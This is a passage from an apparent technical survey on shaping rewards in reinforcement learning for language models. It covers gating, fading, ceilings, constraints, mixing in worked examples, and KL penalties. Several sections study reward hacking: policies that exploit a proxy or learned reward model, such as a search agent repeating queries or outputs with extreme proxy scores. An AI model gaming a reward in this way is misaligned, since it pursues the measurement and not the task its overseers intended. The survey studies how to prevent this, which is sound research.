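For GRPO, that gain overstates the gate's benefit, because average accuracy over all five mathematics benchmarks at a weight of 1 was 68.3% with and without the gate. Cutting the plain length weight to 0.25 also gave 53.3% on AIME, with 4.9% of responses over the limit instead of 29.2%. The gate helped more at the lower weight, raising the five-benchmark average from 68.8% to 70.6%. Under GDPO, it raised the average at both weights, by 1.6 and 1.9 points.

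The gate also loosened the length limit considerably, so part of the improvement may come from letting the model think for longer. Liu and colleagues show that gating reduces the damage from a length reward, but they don't include a run with correctness as the only reward, so we can't tell whether some damage remains.

### Does the gate have to be smooth?

Verma gated the search agent's extra terms with a formula that opens gradually:

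$$R = \text{F1} + \text{F1}\cdot\sigma(\text{F1})\cdot(\text{extra terms}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The factor F1·σ(F1) is 0 for an answer that shares no words with the reference, 0.17 at an F1 of 0.3, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Because σ(F1) only ranges from 0.50 to 0.73, the gate is similar to multiplying by F1 and a constant.

Verma argues that the gate must be smooth because a sudden jump from 0 to 1 would make the reward impossible to differentiate and the updates unstable. This misunderstands how the reward enters the calculation. The gradient that these algorithms follow is

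$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[A(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau)\big]$$

where τ is a rollout, A its advantage and π(τ) the probability that the policy gives it. The derivative acts on the probability. The advantage is just a number, and nothing differentiates the reward that produced it. If a jump in the reward were a problem, training on exact match would be impossible, and Liu and colleagues' gate, which jumps from 0 to 1, would have failed.

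Verma's other argument, that a smooth gate gives a graded signal, is better. Suppose two answers both have an overlap of 0.5, but only one draws on the retrieved passages. A gate that opens only for exact matches gives both the same reward, while Verma's gives slightly more to the answer that uses the passages. The agent can then learn to use the passages before it gets answers exactly right.

The same property brings back part of the original problem. If every answer in a group has an overlap of 0.1, the gate scales the extra terms down to about 5%, but GRPO's normalisation restores them to full size. The extra terms alone then determine the update, even though every answer in the group is nearly worthless. Gating also switches off the penalties, so a search agent that is going to fail anyway is not penalised for running the same query repeatedly.

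Verma then changed the structure of the reward or the training and observed the results:

| Change | Outcome |
|---|---|
| F1 as the only reward | Needless searching and collapse |
| Same terms without the gate | No collapse, but worse results that declined |
| Gate, but no entropy control | No collapse, but accuracy zigzagged and multi-step questions got worse |
| Gate with a constant weight | The worst of the four |

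These support gating to some extent, though Verma describes the outcomes in words rather than scores. The ungated run did not collapse here, while an earlier run with an ungated sum collapsed twice. Since neither run was gated, something else, possibly chance, must account for the difference. None of the four compares a smooth gate with a sudden one. Verma also planned to remove the terms one at a time, but the run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, the run without the search cost stopped at about step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not started.

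### When almost no answer is correct

A gated shaping reward goes only to answers that pass the gate. If a model solves 1% of its tasks, 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, and every rollout in those groups gets a gated reward of 0, which brings back the sparse-reward problem. Verma makes the same point and recommends addressing this before gating, by training on example solutions, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks.

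So whether to gate a shaping reward on correctness depends on why the designer added it. A format reward for a base model that can't yet write its search tags has to be given for wrong answers too, because almost all of the model's early answers are wrong. A length reward isn't useful until the model can solve the problem, so little is lost by gating it.

A gate also doesn't prevent over-compression, in which a brevity bonus keeps shortening answers that are already correct. Liu and colleagues' limit is safer in this respect because once every answer is under 4,000 tokens, a shorter one earns no extra reward.

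### Fading the reward out

Another option is to use the shaping reward early, when it helps most, and then remove it. The simplest schedule lowers the weight in a straight line from w₀ to zero over T updates:

$$w_t = w_0\,\max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

After update T the model trains on the outcome reward alone, which is the right objective, but it may already have learned a habit that further training doesn't remove. A fading process reward helped the video-editing agent, while Wang's household agents still collapsed when the bonus faded too slowly. PIES, an older method for fading out advice, was similarly sensitive to its schedule.

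Under standard GRPO, gradually reducing the weight of a shaping reward doesn't gradually reduce its effect in groups where the answers differ only in that reward, because normalising cancels the weight. Suppose the weight falls linearly from 0.1 to zero at update 200. At update 190 it is 0.005, but in a group of wrong answers, half of them well formatted, the well-formatted answers still get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1. At update 200, all these advantages drop to zero. To fade the effect gradually, a designer can apply the weight after normalising, as GDPO does, or give the bonus in a shrinking share of the groups.

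There is no good theory for choosing T. Bahrpeyma reviews twelve families of methods that change the reward during training, and lists the relationship between the speed of the change and the learner's stability as unresolved. Starting the fade when a measurement reaches a threshold seems more sensible to me than starting it at a fixed time. For example, the fade could begin once 90% of rollouts have the right format, since by then the model has mostly learned it.

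### Putting a ceiling on the reward

Some shaping rewards have no natural maximum, like the bonus for each successful tool call in *SpeechGym*. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, studied ceilings for a related case, chat models trained on a learned reward model. They noticed that models often began to exploit the reward model once its score passed a certain level. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), replaces the score r with

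$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big)$$

where the reference scores belong to M responses to the same prompt from a fixed model. With one reference, raising the score from 0 to 2 points above it adds 0.38 to the reward. Raising it from 4 to 6 points above adds only 0.016, so there is little left to gain from extreme scores.

The table shows how often Gemma2-2B, after training with PPO, beat the supervised model it started from on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. Another language model judged the responses, and the win rates are adjusted for response length. A score of 50% would mean no improvement.

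| Treatment of the reward | After one pass through the data | Best saved version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped around the running average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Scaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR prevented a total collapse, but it did not produce a better model than ordinary PPO stopped at the right moment. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and present PAR as a way to widen the period in which stopping is safe. A wider period is useful when testing takes a lot of resources. Clipping also caps the reward but still failed, probably because its cap was tied to the running average and so rose with the scores.

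There's less reason to expect a ceiling to help with hand-made rewards under GRPO. Most of these rewards, such as the one for format, are already either 0 or 1. Fu and colleagues also saw no reward hacking under GRPO in their set-up, where PAR was only slightly better late in training. GRPO's normalisation also works against the ceiling. If all the scores in a group are 4 to 6 points above the reference, PAR squeezes them into a range of 0.016, and GRPO stretches them out again. A ceiling still helps when the reward is a count, such as the number of tool calls, because once every rollout has reached the maximum rewarded number, there's no difference left to stretch.

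### Turning the shaping reward into a constraint

A designer often wants a behaviour to be good enough, not as common as possible. Training can then maximise the outcome reward on condition that, say, 95% of rollouts have the right format. The usual way to do this is the Lagrangian method, which *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes for language models. It adds the constrained term to the reward with a weight λ, and adjusts λ as training goes on. With a target c and a measured average J, the update is

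$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(c - J)\big)$$

where η sets the speed. If η is 1 and format compliance is 80%, λ grows by 0.15 per update. At 98% it shrinks by 0.03 per update until it reaches zero, and the format reward is gone. The weight comes back if compliance drops.

The delay can be a nuisance. If λ has climbed to 0.6 by the time the model meets the target, it takes another 20 updates at 98% compliance to disappear. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises a more theoretical objection, that the method's guarantees hold only on average over the course of training, while nobody can usefully average the parameters of a large model. It proposes a penalty with a fixed weight that applies only when the average cost J_C exceeds its limit:

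$$\text{loss} = -J_R + \lambda\,\max(J_C,\ 0)$$

Here J_R is the ordinary reward, and the paper measures J_C relative to the limit, so a positive value is a violation. The penalty switches off as soon as the model is back within the limit. The paper proves that any violation remaining at the optimum is bounded, but this doesn't guarantee that training finds the optimum.

In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues introduced a constraint that limits how far training improves a proxy reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains and reimplements the method. Each reward has a proxy point, the value beyond which a higher score no longer goes with better performance. Training steers each reward to its proxy point while keeping the policy close to the starting model. The reward weights can vary between −1 and 1, so a reward that overshoots can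 become a penalty. The original method used a smooth function to keep the weights in that range, but in the reimplementation this left them too high for too long after the model had met its targets, so the reimplementation used simple clipping instead.

For a search agent, the proxy point might be the retrieval rate at which held-out accuracy peaked. The main difficulty is finding this point. The reimplementation trained agents without a KL penalty just to see where a trusted evaluation stopped improving, and a designer who has done that already knows roughly when to stop the original run. The point may also move if the data, the model or another reward changes.

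It is more direct to put the constraint on the task reward. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) does this for exploration bonuses, with a method called EIPO. It trains one policy, π, on the task reward plus the bonus and another, π_E, on the task reward alone. The objective for the first is

$$J_{E+I}(\pi) + \alpha\,\big(J_E(\pi) - J_E(\pi_E)\big)$$

where J_E is the average task reward and J_{E+I} includes the bonus. The algorithm alternates between improving the two policies, each time learning from rollouts by the other one, and updates α after each completed stage of improving π. If π falls behind at the task, α rises and the task reward counts for more. The bonus therefore keeps its influence only while it isn't costing the agent performance.

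*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) extends this to hand-designed rewards. Its method, HEPO, requires the policy to do better at the task than a policy trained on the hand-designed reward. On simulated robots, HEPO had a high probability of beating PPO even when experts had carefully engineered the reward, and it also worked with badly designed rewards. HEPO isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy, and it requires training two policies at once.

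That extra computation is a serious obstacle for large language models. GRPO adds another obstacle, because raising α has no effect in groups where every answer fails. ACOER, the length method that cuts its bonus when accuracy drops, approximates the same idea with less computation and only one policy.

Changing a weight alters how hard each term pushes, but not in which direction. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, looked at conflicts in direction between mathematics and general chat. Even with 90% mathematics in the mix, their model did worse at mathematics than one trained on nothing else. They then removed from each task's update the part that directly opposed the other's, separately for each module of the network. If g₁ and g₂ are the two updates and they point in conflicting directions, g₁ becomes

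$$g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\,g_2$$

and g₂ changes likewise. Over mathematics, chat and instruction-following, this raised average scores by 4.3 points for a Llama model and 4.5 for a Qwen model. The same operation could remove the part of a format update that opposes the outcome update, but these experiments mixed different tasks, not several rewards for one task.

### The risk of tuning by hand

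With every method so far, the designer still has to choose numbers, and most people do this by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward that way. A reward chosen by trial and error may suit one algorithm and its settings without being good in general. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting too, but they mean that the designer has fitted the reward to the algorithm.

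Booth and colleagues tested it in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Rewarding the agent for not being thirsty is a shaping reward, since drinking is only a means to eating. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They took nine values for each number, dropped the combinations that obviously reward the wrong thing, and were left with 5,196 reward functions.

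They trained agents with these rewards under different discount factors and learning rates, usually ten agents per setting, and also compared several algorithms, including PPO. Some rewards did well in one setting and badly in another, and the ranking of the rewards in one setting was largely uncorrelated with their ranking in another. They scored each reward by the agent's performance over all of training, so some of this reflects how fast the agents learned rather than how good they eventually became.

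They then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for the same kind of task. 68% overfitted the reward to the algorithm and settings they chose, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy didn't do the task properly. Many had set the reward for each situation according to how good that situation was. But the algorithm adds up the rewards over time, so an agent can earn more from a long stay in a mediocre situation than from a short visit to a good one.

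A grid world with four numbers is much simpler than a language model, but *GDPO* reports a similar pattern. At a weight of 1, gating the length reward did not improve average accuracy under GRPO but raised it by 1.6 points under GDPO. A weight that worked in one published recipe is therefore only a starting point for another, and a fair comparison between two algorithms requires tuning the reward separately for each.

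## Does bringing back supervised examples help?

Worked examples give a model correct answers to learn from. Gating or fading a shaping reward can stop it from misdirecting the model, but doesn't provide those answers. Worked examples have helped most where the model almost never succeeded by itself. Nobody seems to have tested them directly on a plateau caused by a shaping reward, so the evidence for using them there comes from more general results.

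### What a worked solution adds

Suppose the search agent gets all eight of its attempts at a question wrong, and four of them earn a format bonus of 0.1. As in the earlier group of four, the advantages are 1 and −1, so the update reinforces only the format. A worked solution to the same question contains the searches for the director and the birthplace, as well as the right answer. Supervised fine-tuning on that solution makes it more likely, even if the agent would never have written it on its own.

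The two methods follow these directions:

$$\text{RL: } \sum_y \pi(y)\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) \qquad\qquad \text{SFT: } \nabla\log\pi(y^*)$$

The reinforcement learning gradient sums over all possible rollouts y and weights each by its probability, so a correct rollout that the policy almost never produces adds almost nothing. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a batch of 1,024 attempts has about a 10% chance of containing a success. The supervised gradient raises the probability of the worked solution y* even if the policy never samples it.

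A designer can add the two losses together:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The weight μ sets how strongly the model imitates the expert. Suppose the model can copy the expert's long method, which it carries out correctly 60% of the time, or use its own shorter method, which works 70% of the time. If it picks the expert's method with probability q, its average reward is 0.7 − 0.1q and the supervised loss is −ln q. With raw rewards, the total loss is lowest at q = 10μ. At μ = 0.01 the model copies the expert 10% of the time, and at 0.1 or above it always does, although its own method is better. If its own method never worked, copying the expert would improve both the reward and the supervised loss. A large μ therefore suits the start of training, but keeping it constant can hold the model back later.

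In 2018, Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced DAPG in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*. They trained a simulated hand to imitate a few human demonstrations, then kept a supervised term during reinforcement learning and reduced its weight with every update. DAPG learned from sparse rewards on tasks where reinforcement learning from scratch needed hand-designed shaping rewards. OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, InstructGPT, used a related term to keep training on ordinary pretraining text. This reduced the loss of older skills but did not show the model how to solve new tasks.

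### Four ways to combine them

The most common approach is a warm start, which is supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did this twice for DeepSeek-R1. It first fine-tuned a base model on thousands of long worked solutions and ran reinforcement learning. It then collected good outputs from the resulting model, fine-tuned on those, and ran reinforcement learning again. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls supervised training essential when a model can't generate enough successful samples.

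A second approach keeps a constant supervised term throughout reinforcement learning, and a third alternates between supervised training and reinforcement learning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) took the third approach in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*. They first trained one copy of a mathematics model with reinforcement learning and another with supervised training, each for 120 steps. Supervised training did better on questions the original model had failed eight times out of eight, but it also made the model fail some questions it used to get right. Their method, ReLIFT, therefore saves worked solutions only for questions that every rollout failed, and runs one supervised step whenever it has enough of them. When they ran a supervised step after every reinforcement learning step, training collapsed.

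The fourth approach puts expert solutions among the rollouts. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced LUFFY, a method that gave each group seven of the model's own attempts and one solution by DeepSeek-R1. If the model's attempts all fail, the expert solution gets a large positive advantage, which shrinks as the model improves. On a set of hard problems, the reward of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell to zero with ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily with LUFFY.

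An expert solution in the group could also weaken the effect of a misleading bonus. If an expert solution that earns 1.1 replaces one badly formatted attempt in the group of eight failures above, it gets an advantage of 2.62, while the well-formatted failures get −0.25 and the badly formatted ones −0.54. The gap between good and bad format falls from 2 to 0.29, or to 0.03 if the bonus is 0.01. These figures are only calculated, and Yan and colleagues' experiments don't test them, because they used no format or length reward and did not divide by the standard deviation.

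### A bug in the baselines

Yan and colleagues found that LUFFY beat a warm start, and several later papers reported similar wins for mixed methods. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced many of these wins to software bugs. Training programs often split a batch into pieces and add up the gradients. In one common configuration, DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, passed on only the gradient from the first piece. A second bug gave the wrong weights to batches of different lengths. The bugs weakened the supervised models used for comparison but did not affect the mixed methods. Fixing both raised the average score of one supervised model from 48.3% to 54.0%.

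The table compares results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks. Both teams used essentially the same questions and the same solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

| Training | Yan and colleagues | Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.5% | – |
| Supervised only | 44.1% | 52.2% |
| Constant supervised term | 40.1% | – |
| Warm start, then reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 57.0% |
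| Expert solutions among rollouts (LUFFY) | 50.1% | 46.3% |
| Alternating (ReLIFT) | – | 48.8% |

The corrected warm start beats the higher of the two LUFFY scores by 6.9 points. Limozin and colleagues ran the corrected warm start with three seeds but reproduced LUFFY and ReLIFT with only one each. On a slightly different set of six tests, Ma and colleagues reported 52.6% for ReLIFT, 50.8% for their better warm start and 46.9% for reinforcement learning. The corrected warm start averages 58.9% on that set. Most of its gain came early, since it reached 55.6% on the tests in the table after 50 reinforcement updates at a higher learning rate.

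The difference was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which starts out weaker at mathematics. The warm start reached 43.7%, and the best published mixed method reached 21.5%. After supervised training, about 60% of the model's attempts earned the reward at the start of reinforcement learning. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, that share never rose above 30% in 500 updates. A weak model apparently learns too slowly from a single expert solution among many failures. Limozin and colleagues did not try adding a mixed method after a proper warm start, which might work better still.

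The constant supervised term has the weakest record. Yan and colleagues found that it did worse than either method alone. Ma and colleagues report a respectable 48.6% for it, but that row of their table has the same six response lengths and three of the same six accuracies as the row for supervised training, so part of it was probably copied by mistake.

### Fading the examples and choosing the tokens

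Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, tested the weight more directly. Their method, CHORD, uses the loss (1 − μ)L_GRPO + μL_SFT. Lowering μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over 200 updates worked better than any fixed value they tried. Fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.5 did worse than 0.02, which was hardly better than reinforcement learning alone. The starting model already had its own concise style, and the supervised data consisted of only 5,000 worked mathematics solutions.

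On AMC, a set of competition problems, reinforcement learning alone scored 52.1%, the better warm start 58.4% and the fading schedule 60.8%. Limozin and colleagues list CHORD among the methods whose baselines may need checking, but they did not retest it.

A second version of CHORD scored 62.5% by learning more from some expert tokens than others. It multiplies each expert token's loss by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. LUFFY also reweights tokens, but very differently. The next table shows how strongly each method raises an expert token's score, leaving out constants such as μ and the advantage. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

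| Method | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain supervised term | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Expert rollout without reweighting | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.010 |
| LUFFY | 0.082 | 0.069 | 0.001 |
| CHORD with token weights | 0.010 | 0.125 | 0.0001 |

Without reweighting, an expert rollout mostly strengthens choices the model was already considering. Yan and colleagues found that this made entropy collapse and accuracy level off. LUFFY updates the model about as strongly on surprising tokens as on uncertain ones, so the model can learn unfamiliar steps. CHORD almost ignores surprising tokens to preserve a style that already works. A model that lacks the necessary skill probably needs weighting closer to LUFFY's, or a warm start.

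### Correcting the student's own attempts

Worked solutions show a model how to continue when everything has gone well, but not how to continue after its own poor first search. In on-policy distillation, the student model generates the rollout and learns to match a stronger teacher model's probabilities for each next token.

Kotoge, Nishimura and Ma (2025), in *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?*, used this to train a search agent of only 0.5 billion parameters, with a 3-billion-parameter agent as the teacher. The student first learns from the teacher's correct rollouts. During reinforcement learning, it then earns

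$$r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ -\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The second line is a kind of shaping reward, because it gives failed attempts different scores. But a KL divergence is never negative, so no wrong answer can earn more than 0 and every correct one earns 1. Average exact match over seven question-answering datasets was:

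| Training | Exact match |
|---|---|
| None | 0.006 |
| PPO | 0.238 |
| Supervised warm start, then PPO | 0.289 |
| Distillation only | 0.298 |
| Distillation, then PPO without the teacher | 0.306 |
| Distillation, then PPO with the teacher (DGPO) | 0.329 |
| The teacher itself | 0.353 |

Without the initial distillation, the full method reached 0.320 and then collapsed at about step 800. Replacing PPO with GRPO also led to an early collapse. Applying the KL term to every rollout instead of only the wrong ones gave 0.314, which supports limiting the term to wrong rollouts.

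Verma recommends on-policy distillation for the software-repair agent that stayed stable but hardly fixed any bugs. The proposed loss is the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), summed over the student's tokens. Teacher and student must use the same tokenizer and conversation format. The loss must exclude tool output, or the student would learn to predict test logs. Verma also advises choosing tasks that the teacher can solve but the student can't yet.

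Verma argues that this avoids the sparse-reward problem because every token carries a signal. The signal can still be very weak. For a token with student probability π and teacher probability π_T, the gradient of the reverse KL with respect to the token's score is

$$\pi\left(\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_T} - D_{\text{KL}}\right)$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives the right one a probability of 0.0001 while the teacher gives it 0.9. Training on the student's own samples gives a gradient of about −0.001, while training on the teacher's samples gives −0.9, roughly 800 times as much. Verma suggests a supervised warm start if the student can't write valid tool calls, and the same reasoning applies to any necessary step that the student almost never generates.

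### What imitation can cost

Models trained on an expert's examples tend to copy its style before its skill. Before training, Zhang and colleagues' model used 659 tokens per mathematics answer, while DeepSeek-R1's examples averaged 6,132. After one pass through the examples, the model used 9,966 tokens per answer and scored slightly lower on AMC than before. The team separately trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on tool-use examples, and its score on a tool-use benchmark fell from 46.2% to 34.0% after one pass. Longer supervised training recovered both losses, and later reinforcement learning shortened the answers. If the shaping term penalises length, it will favour shorter answers while long examples teach the model to write longer ones.

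Supervised training can also make a model forget. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a card game in which they combined four numbers to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, but in a second test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy under the changed rule peaked early in supervised training and then fell, while accuracy under the original rule kept rising. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss but rarely beat the early peak. On broader tests outside mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 55.3% to 51.1% during supervised training and recovered to 54.6% with reinforcement learning.

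One reason may be that the supervised loss measures only how well the model predicts the solution it was given. If two formulas both make 24, training on one takes probability away from the other, even though both would earn the outcome reward.

A high score after supervised training is a poor predictor of the score after reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), repeating a smaller set of examples raised MATH-500 accuracy by 8.75% after supervised training, but training without that repetition gave a 5.94% better result after reinforcement learning. In *PriFT* (2026), one of the supervised methods compared had a stronger starting score but gained less from reinforcement learning, especially when the model had 16 attempts per problem, probably because its solutions had become too similar.

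Stopping too early can be just as harmful. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), the benefit of later reinforcement learning jumped after about 2,000 supervised steps and held up with further training. However, the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which early checkpoints were better starting points. In the card game, reinforcement learning helped only when it started from the middle of supervised training, when the model got about 40% to 80% of the original problems right. That range isn't universal, since Limozin and colleagues started above 80% with their Qwen model and still gained 4.8 points. Before choosing a checkpoint, it makes sense to sample several attempts per question from each candidate and count the questions that get both right and wrong answers.

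The examples also have to suit the student. Kotoge and colleagues got better results by keeping only the teacher's correct rollouts. A 7-billion-parameter teacher was more accurate than the 3-billion-parameter one but produced a slightly worse student, which scored 0.323. A student can outperform its teacher on some tasks when reinforcement learning continues alongside the teacher's supervision. DGPO's student beat its 3-billion-parameter teacher on three of the seven datasets, though not on average.

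### The missing test

None of these comparisons tests whether adding examples helps a run that stalled under a shaping reward recover. LUFFY and DGPO show that examples can improve ordinary reinforcement learning, but LUFFY's experiments used no format or length reward, and DGPO rewarded only exact matches apart from its teacher term. Verma started from a plateau and partly blamed shaping for it, but tested distillation only on grade-school mathematics that the student could already do.

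The card game provides only indirect evidence on this question. Jin, Luan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning alone can lower scores on unfamiliar tests when the model isn't yet competent at the task. They explain that a weak model gets too few positive rewards to learn from. Supervised training beforehand may therefore prevent a plateau caused by rare successes, but this doesn't show that examples can help a model that has already stopped improving under a shaping reward.

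Kotoge and colleagues' results also show why a plateau that seems to be caused by a shaping reward may have another cause. On one dataset, the agent trained with PPO alone, without a retrieval bonus, found a passage containing the answer with its first search 71.1% of the time, compared with 68.2% for its teacher. Yet it answered only 30.6% of the questions correctly, while the teacher answered 36.5%. The PPO agent still did worse than the teacher when the researchers supplied the right passage, so examples of how to use passages would probably help it more than a change to the reward.

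A direct test would train four copies of a checkpoint from the plateau, one for each combination of shaping reward (kept or removed) and worked solutions (included or left out). If the solutions helped only without the shaping reward, that reward would still be pulling the model away from the task. If they helped equally with and without it, the model was more likely missing a skill. A fifth copy, trained only on the solutions, would show whether reinforcement learning was still helping.

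## Do KL penalties and entropy bonuses help?

A KL penalty limits how far training moves the policy from a reference model, and an entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out. Both leave the existing reward terms unchanged and add no examples. They can prevent a collapse or postpone a decline, but neither makes a misleading shaping reward agree with the task.

### What a KL penalty does to a bonus

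With a penalty of strength β, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where y is a rollout and π_ref is the reference model. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. When this replaces R in the objective, π_ref cancels and leaves

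$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π*. For any two rollouts, training to this optimum multiplies their odds by exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference in their rewards:

| β | Effect of a 0.1 bonus on the odds | Effect of a correct answer worth 1 |
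|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.1 | × 2.7 |
| 0.1 | × 2.7 (e) | × 22,000 (e¹⁰) |
| 0.04 | × 12 (e²·⁵) | × e²⁵ |
| 0.001 | × e¹⁰⁰ | × e¹⁰⁰⁰ |

The same bonus has a mild effect at β = 0.1 and an overwhelming one at β = 0.001, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. But the bonus's exponent is a tenth of the correct answer's in every row. Raising β to restrain a format bonus therefore weakens the effect of the reward for correct answers in the same proportion.

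A well-chosen β can still help. The earlier search agent repeats a query in 1% of its rollouts, and those rollouts earn the highest proxy reward. Its accuracy peaks at 49% when β is about 0.6, up from 39% before training. If repeated queries earned nothing, accuracy would approach 60% as β shrank.

Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the size of a formatting bonus cancels out when every answer to a question is wrong. If a share p of those answers are well formatted and the group is large, the advantages of formatted and unformatted answers differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is at least 2. With β = 0.1, the reward and the KL penalty therefore balance only after the odds of good formatting have grown by a factor of at least e²⁰.

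A designer can estimate the effect of β before training, because the covariance formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues needs only rollouts from the starting model. The estimate approaches the exact value as the number of rollouts grows, but a small sample can miss important behaviour. There is a 37% chance that none of 100 rollouts contains the repeated queries, and a tiny β would then wrongly appear safe. Training may also not reach π*. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' tests on safety and summarisation, PPO and GRPO earned less reward than the theoretical maximum at the same KL divergence.

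### A penalty that acts like early stopping

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) reports an early experiment on this question. Because human judgments are expensive, the team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict its preferences. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model on each proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

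The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(u - v\ln d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(u - v\,d)$$

Best-of-n samples n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, without any training. The constants u and v depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(u/v − 1), so the peak comes at a smaller d when v is larger relative to u. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

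Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It only made the policy settle closer to that model, which they compare to early stopping. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, so it widened the gap between the measured reward and the real one. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Even their runs without a penalty had some restraint, because PPO limits how far each update can move the policy.

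If the KL penalty only has the effect of stopping training early, saving checkpoints and testing them on held-out questions has the same effect without having to guess β. Karwowski and colleagues' geometric stopping rule is another way to choose when to stop.

Later work mostly extended these findings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study varied the amount of preference data but found no scaling law for it, so it remains unclear how far a policy can safely move from its starting point with a given amount of data.

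### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the starting model. Outputs with rewards of at least 1,000 occur once in a million rollouts. Raising that to once in a thousand adds at least 1 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.006. Getting the same gain from outputs with rewards of at least a million requires a KL divergence of about 0.00001. The policy can therefore earn a large reward while staying almost identical to the starting model, without doing any better at the real task. If the probability of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 1 in both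 cases.

When the reward's error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty improves true performance, without limit if quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for chat and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also note that training may not find the catastrophic policies that exist in theory.

Most hand-made shaping rewards avoid this failure because they have a maximum. They can still cause ordinary over-optimisation, as in the repeated-queries example.

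### Penalising the situations a policy reaches

The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities, so it can miss a small change that builds up over many steps. *Correlated Proxies* gives an example from a diabetes treatment simulator, where the proxy reward puts weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

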